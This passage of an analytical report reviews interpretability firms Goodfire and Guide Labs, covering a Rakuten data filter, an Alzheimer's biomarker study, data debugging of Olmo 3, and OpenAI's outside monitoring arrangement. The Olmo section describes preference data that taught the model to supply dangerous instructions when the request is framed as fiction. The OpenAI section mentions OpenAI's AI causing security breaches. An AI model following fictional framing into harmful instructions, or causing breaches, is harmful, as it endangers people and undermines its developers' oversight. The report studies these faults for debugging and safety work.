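The autoencoder itself helped with the move from artificial to real messages. This surprised Goodfire, because Kantamneni and others had found that autoencoder probes did poorly when the test data differed from the training data. Goodfire suggests the results may differ because its data changed more between training and use than theirs did, its autoencoder had fewer internal features than most, and labelling single tokens is a different task from classifying whole passages. Language may also matter, since Llama 3.1 does not officially support Japanese and the autoencoder brought no advantage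 on English messages alone.

Ordinary probes beat autoencoders in *SynthSAEBench* (2026). Researchers generated artificial activity from internal features they had chosen, so they knew the right answers. Probes trained on the raw activity reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. But the probes had a very large supply of correctly labelled examples, and these came from the same source as the test data. Rakuten had neither advantage, so the two results are compatible.

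Rakuten got a working filter, which Goodfire describes as the first known use of sparse autoencoders to guard a company's language model. A simpler method was at least as accurate, but Goodfire argues for the probe because it is more flexible. If Rakuten later wants to detect passport numbers or medical details, it can train another small probe on activity it already records, without risking harm to the existing detectors. This argument is reasonable for a company with dozens of rules to enforce but weak for one with a single rule.

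Llama runs alongside the model that talks to customers, and the probe uses Llama's activity only to classify text, so it doesn't explain how Rakuten's agents reach their answers. This arrangement lets Goodfire serve a company that rents its main model from someone else and has no access to that model's internal activity.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) calls Prima Mente one of Goodfire's first customers. Prima Mente owned its model, Pleiades, but didn't know what the model had learned. Pleiades has 7 billion weights, and Prima Mente trained it on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help to switch genes on and off. Researchers then used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers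 for Alzheimer's detection*, Prima Mente had thousands of possible signals and limited laboratory time to investigate them, so Goodfire's scientists joined its team to narrow the list.

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes showed Pleiades represented both the methylation and the length of each fragment. Probes can't show which of these the diagnosis depended on, so the scientists trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and used gradients to score each internal feature's effect on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. The scientists had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

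They then tested the idea without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate input variables. They repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the 11 variables that passed at least 90 times. A logistic regression on those 11 is as readable as a lender's scorecard. The training data came from an Oxford study of 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's, and the independent test group had 25 people:

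| What the simple classifier used | AUC on the test group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, these figures are very uncertain. If 12 had the disease and 13 didn't, an AUC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier correctly ranked about 122 of the 156 possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person. The interval runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. It overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so the evidence that fragment length works better on new patients is suggestive at most.

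The classifier failed on people with Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51, which Goodfire takes as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. The failure could also mean that the classifier had learned some quirk of how both Alzheimer's studies handled their blood samples. Goodfire warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease.

These limits are hard to reconcile with the company's publicity. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses). Prima Mente was still checking the signal in the laboratory when Goodfire published its customer story.

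A simpler method might have found the same thing. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect tumours, so someone could have tried it for Alzheimer's without examining a model's internals. But they would have had to think of it, and the published work on Alzheimer's pointed towards methylation. The customer gained a reason to test one idea before thousands of others, which is worth paying for when experiments are slow. Google DeepMind's team also found autoencoders useful for this sort of open-ended search.

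Goodfire has similar partnerships with the Arc Institute, on a DNA model called Evo 2, and with the Mayo Clinic. In its work with the Mayo Clinic, Goodfire reports record accuracy at predicting which of 839,000 genetic variants cause disease.

### Tracing a fault to Olmo's training data

Goodfire searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), for the source of a fault. Developers often finish a language model with preference training, in which they show it hundreds of thousands of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and adjust it to favour the preferred kind. This can teach the model behaviour that nobody intended. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, such as one for dangerous instructions in the form of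 a short story.

Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual examples. In a hypothetical pair of this kind, the prompt asks for a scene in which a chemist explains how to make a poison. The preferred response contains a usable recipe, and the rejected response declines to give one. A few hundred such pairs could teach the model that fiction makes a dangerous request acceptable. The researchers made targeted changes to the data and tested whether Olmo became safer without losing its other gains.

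The method, which Goodfire calls predictive data debugging, is used before the full training run to estimate which behaviours a dataset will strengthen. It also revealed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change no one would have tested for.

Someone who already knew about the harmful stories could have asked another language model to search the data for pairs like the one about the chemist. The pond stories are better evidence for Goodfire's approach, because a search needs a description of what to look for, and nobody would have written one for the pond stories.

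The project also offers better evidence of cause and effect than most interpretability research. Goodfire could alter one component and compare the result with the official Olmo because Ai2 publishes the data, the training recipe and intermediate versions of the model, which few companies do. Since Goodfire used this public material, the project is evidence about the method more than about what customers will pay. The most obvious buyers are the large AI developers, which own the models and the data and are responsible for the faults.

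### OpenAI's offer and the work inside OpenAI

One of those developers, OpenAI, considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times. The talks took place over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A price above $5 billion would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation and more than five times what Dynatrace agreed to pay for Arize.

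There was no sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

Goodfire's researchers are to work inside OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI assigns Goodfire "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire will use its own platform to analyse the models' internal activity. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety. Goodfire also announced the arrangement, and OpenAI expects it to publish what it learns as the work goes on.

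Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was glad that OpenAI was getting the help but thought this looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI, however, presented the programme as independent assessment, and Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, objected to auditors "being hired to do a specific job". OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

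Goodfire's description closely fits Korbak's objection, since Goodfire's main readers are the people whose models it examines. That is less of a problem for debugging than for auditing. A developer looking for a fault in a training run has good reason to give its contractor the data, but the public needs to know about faults that the developer would prefer to keep quiet. Goodfire's position is also unusual because Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, owns a stake in the company.

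The talks and the contract are the best evidence so far that a large AI developer wants what Goodfire offers. They do not show that Goodfire's methods can explain incidents like that summer's breaches. Neither company has published a price for the work.

### The argument over Cammarata's essay

During the talks, Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Cammarata endorsed Goodfire in 2024 and later joined it. One admirer called his 26,000-word October essay on reading single neurons the most important AI paper of the year.

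*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes separate objections from three critics. Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton said it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much.

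Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said his findings were not a full solution and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. But he stood by his message as a source of hope for people working on AI safety, and said he and his colleagues would soon publish technical results on modern language models.

Goodfire tested descriptions of neurons in the Qwen model by their effects, which partly answers the first half of Potts's objection, at least for that model. The second half stands because there are too many neurons for a person to follow. Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% for how much researchers understand is harder to assess because there is no agreed unit for understanding. It is better read as a statement that very little is known.

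Nanda's judgement seems the most reasonable on current evidence. For a customer, readable neurons would mostly make the work cheaper, since nobody would have to train an autoencoder first. They would also make it easier for competitors or the customer's own engineers to do the same job without Goodfire.

### Guide Labs and Steerling-8B

Goodfire looks for concepts in already-trained models, while Guide Labs trains models in which many concepts are labelled from the start. Guide Labs' approach extends Cynthia Rudin's case for readable models to language models. Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 randomisation tests of saliency maps, founded Guide Labs with Aya Abdelsalam Ismail. TechCrunch reported that the company came through the start-up programme Y Combinator and raised $9 million in 2024.

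In February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights that it had trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Before the model scores possible next tokens, it splits its internal activity $h$ into three parts:

$h = \sum_k s_k e_k + \sum_j t_j d_j + r$

The first sum covers about 33,000 known concepts, which were labeled before training. Each has a direction $e_k$ and a strength $s_k$. The second sum covers about 100,000 discovered concepts, which the model formed by itself, with directions $d_j$ and strengths $t_j$. The remainder $r$ is everything the two sums leave out. The score for a word $w$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, with weights $u_w$, so each concept contributes its strength multiplied by $u_w \cdot e_k$ if it is known or $u_w \cdot d_j$ if it is discovered.

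Suppose a lender gives such a model an applicant's file and asks for a decision. The score for the word "decline" might break down like this:

| Part of the activity | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Known concept: missed payments | 1.2 |
| Known concept: high debt | 0.8 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 |
| Remainder | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.8 |

The parts add up exactly, like the points on a scorecard, and the software doesn't have to run the model on altered copies of the file. An engineer can also set a concept's strength to zero and see what the model writes.

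Guide Labs reports that concepts supply more than 84% of the contributions to the model's output on text it had not seen in training. This is a good sign, because a model trained this way could have sent most of its information through the remainder. But the 84% figure apparently counts discovered concepts along with known ones. In the table, the two together supply 2.5 of the 2.8 points, or 89%, while the concepts labeled from the start supply only 71%. Someone still has to work out what the discovered concepts mean, as with an autoencoder's internal features.

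In another of the company's tests, the model detected known concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962. Guide Labs also says Steerling-8B performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data, and Adebayo told TechCrunch it has about 90% of the capability of existing models. These are the company's own measurements, but anyone can download the model and repeat them. Other AI models helped label the training text, so their common mistakes could become part of a concept's meaning.

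The exact addition covers only the final step. Each concept's strength is calculated by ordinary neural-network layers, which are as hard to interpret as any others. If "missed payments" contributes 1.2 points, the table doesn't show whether the model was responding to a missed payment in the file or to something that often accompanies one, such as a letter from a debt collector about somebody else's account. Guide Labs says it can also trace an output back to the training data and to the input text, though tracing it to the input raises the old problem of attribution again.

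It pitches to regulated firms, including lenders. In TechCrunch's example, a model that assesses loan applicants should consider their financial records but not their race, and a lender could enforce this by suppressing the concept of race. This would probably not be enough, because a language model that can't use the concept of race may still use a postcode or a first name. Similarly, dropping input variables did not reliably narrow the gap between ethnic groups in Blattner and colleagues' tests. The lender would have to compare approval rates between groups, as with any other model.

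### Lenders, insurers and the decline letter

There is no public evidence that a lender or an insurer pays Goodfire or Guide Labs to explain its decisions, though either company may have unannounced contracts. None of the partners named in Goodfire's funding announcements and case studies is mainly a lender or an insurer. Rakuten owns a bank, a card company and insurers, but the filter that Goodfire built for it protects messages to AI agents. Goodfire obtained a SOC 2 security certificate in May 2026, which large companies often require of suppliers and which would make selling to a bank easier.

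The lack of known customers isn't surprising. Most complex credit models are boosted trees, which have no internal activations for a probe or an autoencoder to analyze. Their input variables already have names, so a lender can convert attribution scores directly into reason codes. An insurer whose pricing model is a set of tables needs even less help. Supervisors haven't created much demand either, since the American guidance on banks' models excludes generative AI.

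Mechanistic methods could be more useful if lenders let neural networks read raw text. Imagine a network that reads three months of an applicant's bank transactions. Attribution would score hundreds of separate lines, which is no basis for a short letter. An internal feature labelled "gambling payments" could summarise forty of them. Suppose that the lender declines anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, and that its engineers reset internal features to their average among approved applicants:

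| Internal features reset | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Gambling payments | 13% |
| Irregular income | 18% |
| Both | 11% |

Averaged over the two possible orders, gambling payments account for 8 points and irregular income for 3. The lender could give "frequent gambling payments" as its first reason, and Regulation B does not prohibit this. The reason is specific, and the applicant can check it.

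The label is the weak point, because the reason must describe what the lender's system scored for this applicant, and a label that is right for most people can be wrong for one. Suppose the applicant works in a betting shop, and the internal feature responds to the employer's name on their monthly wages. The arithmetic in the table would be the same, but the lender would accuse the applicant of gambling because of where they work. If the label were right for 95% of the people given this reason, 50 in every thousand would still get a false one.

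The lender could catch this mistake with an older method by deleting the supposed gambling payments from the file, running the model again, and checking whether the predicted risk fell. The betting-shop employee's file would have no such payments to delete. The lender would get a possible reason from the internal feature and test it by altering the file. Goodfire's case studies include no test of this kind on a credit or insurance model, and Guide Labs's loan applicant example is a proposal without results from a lender.
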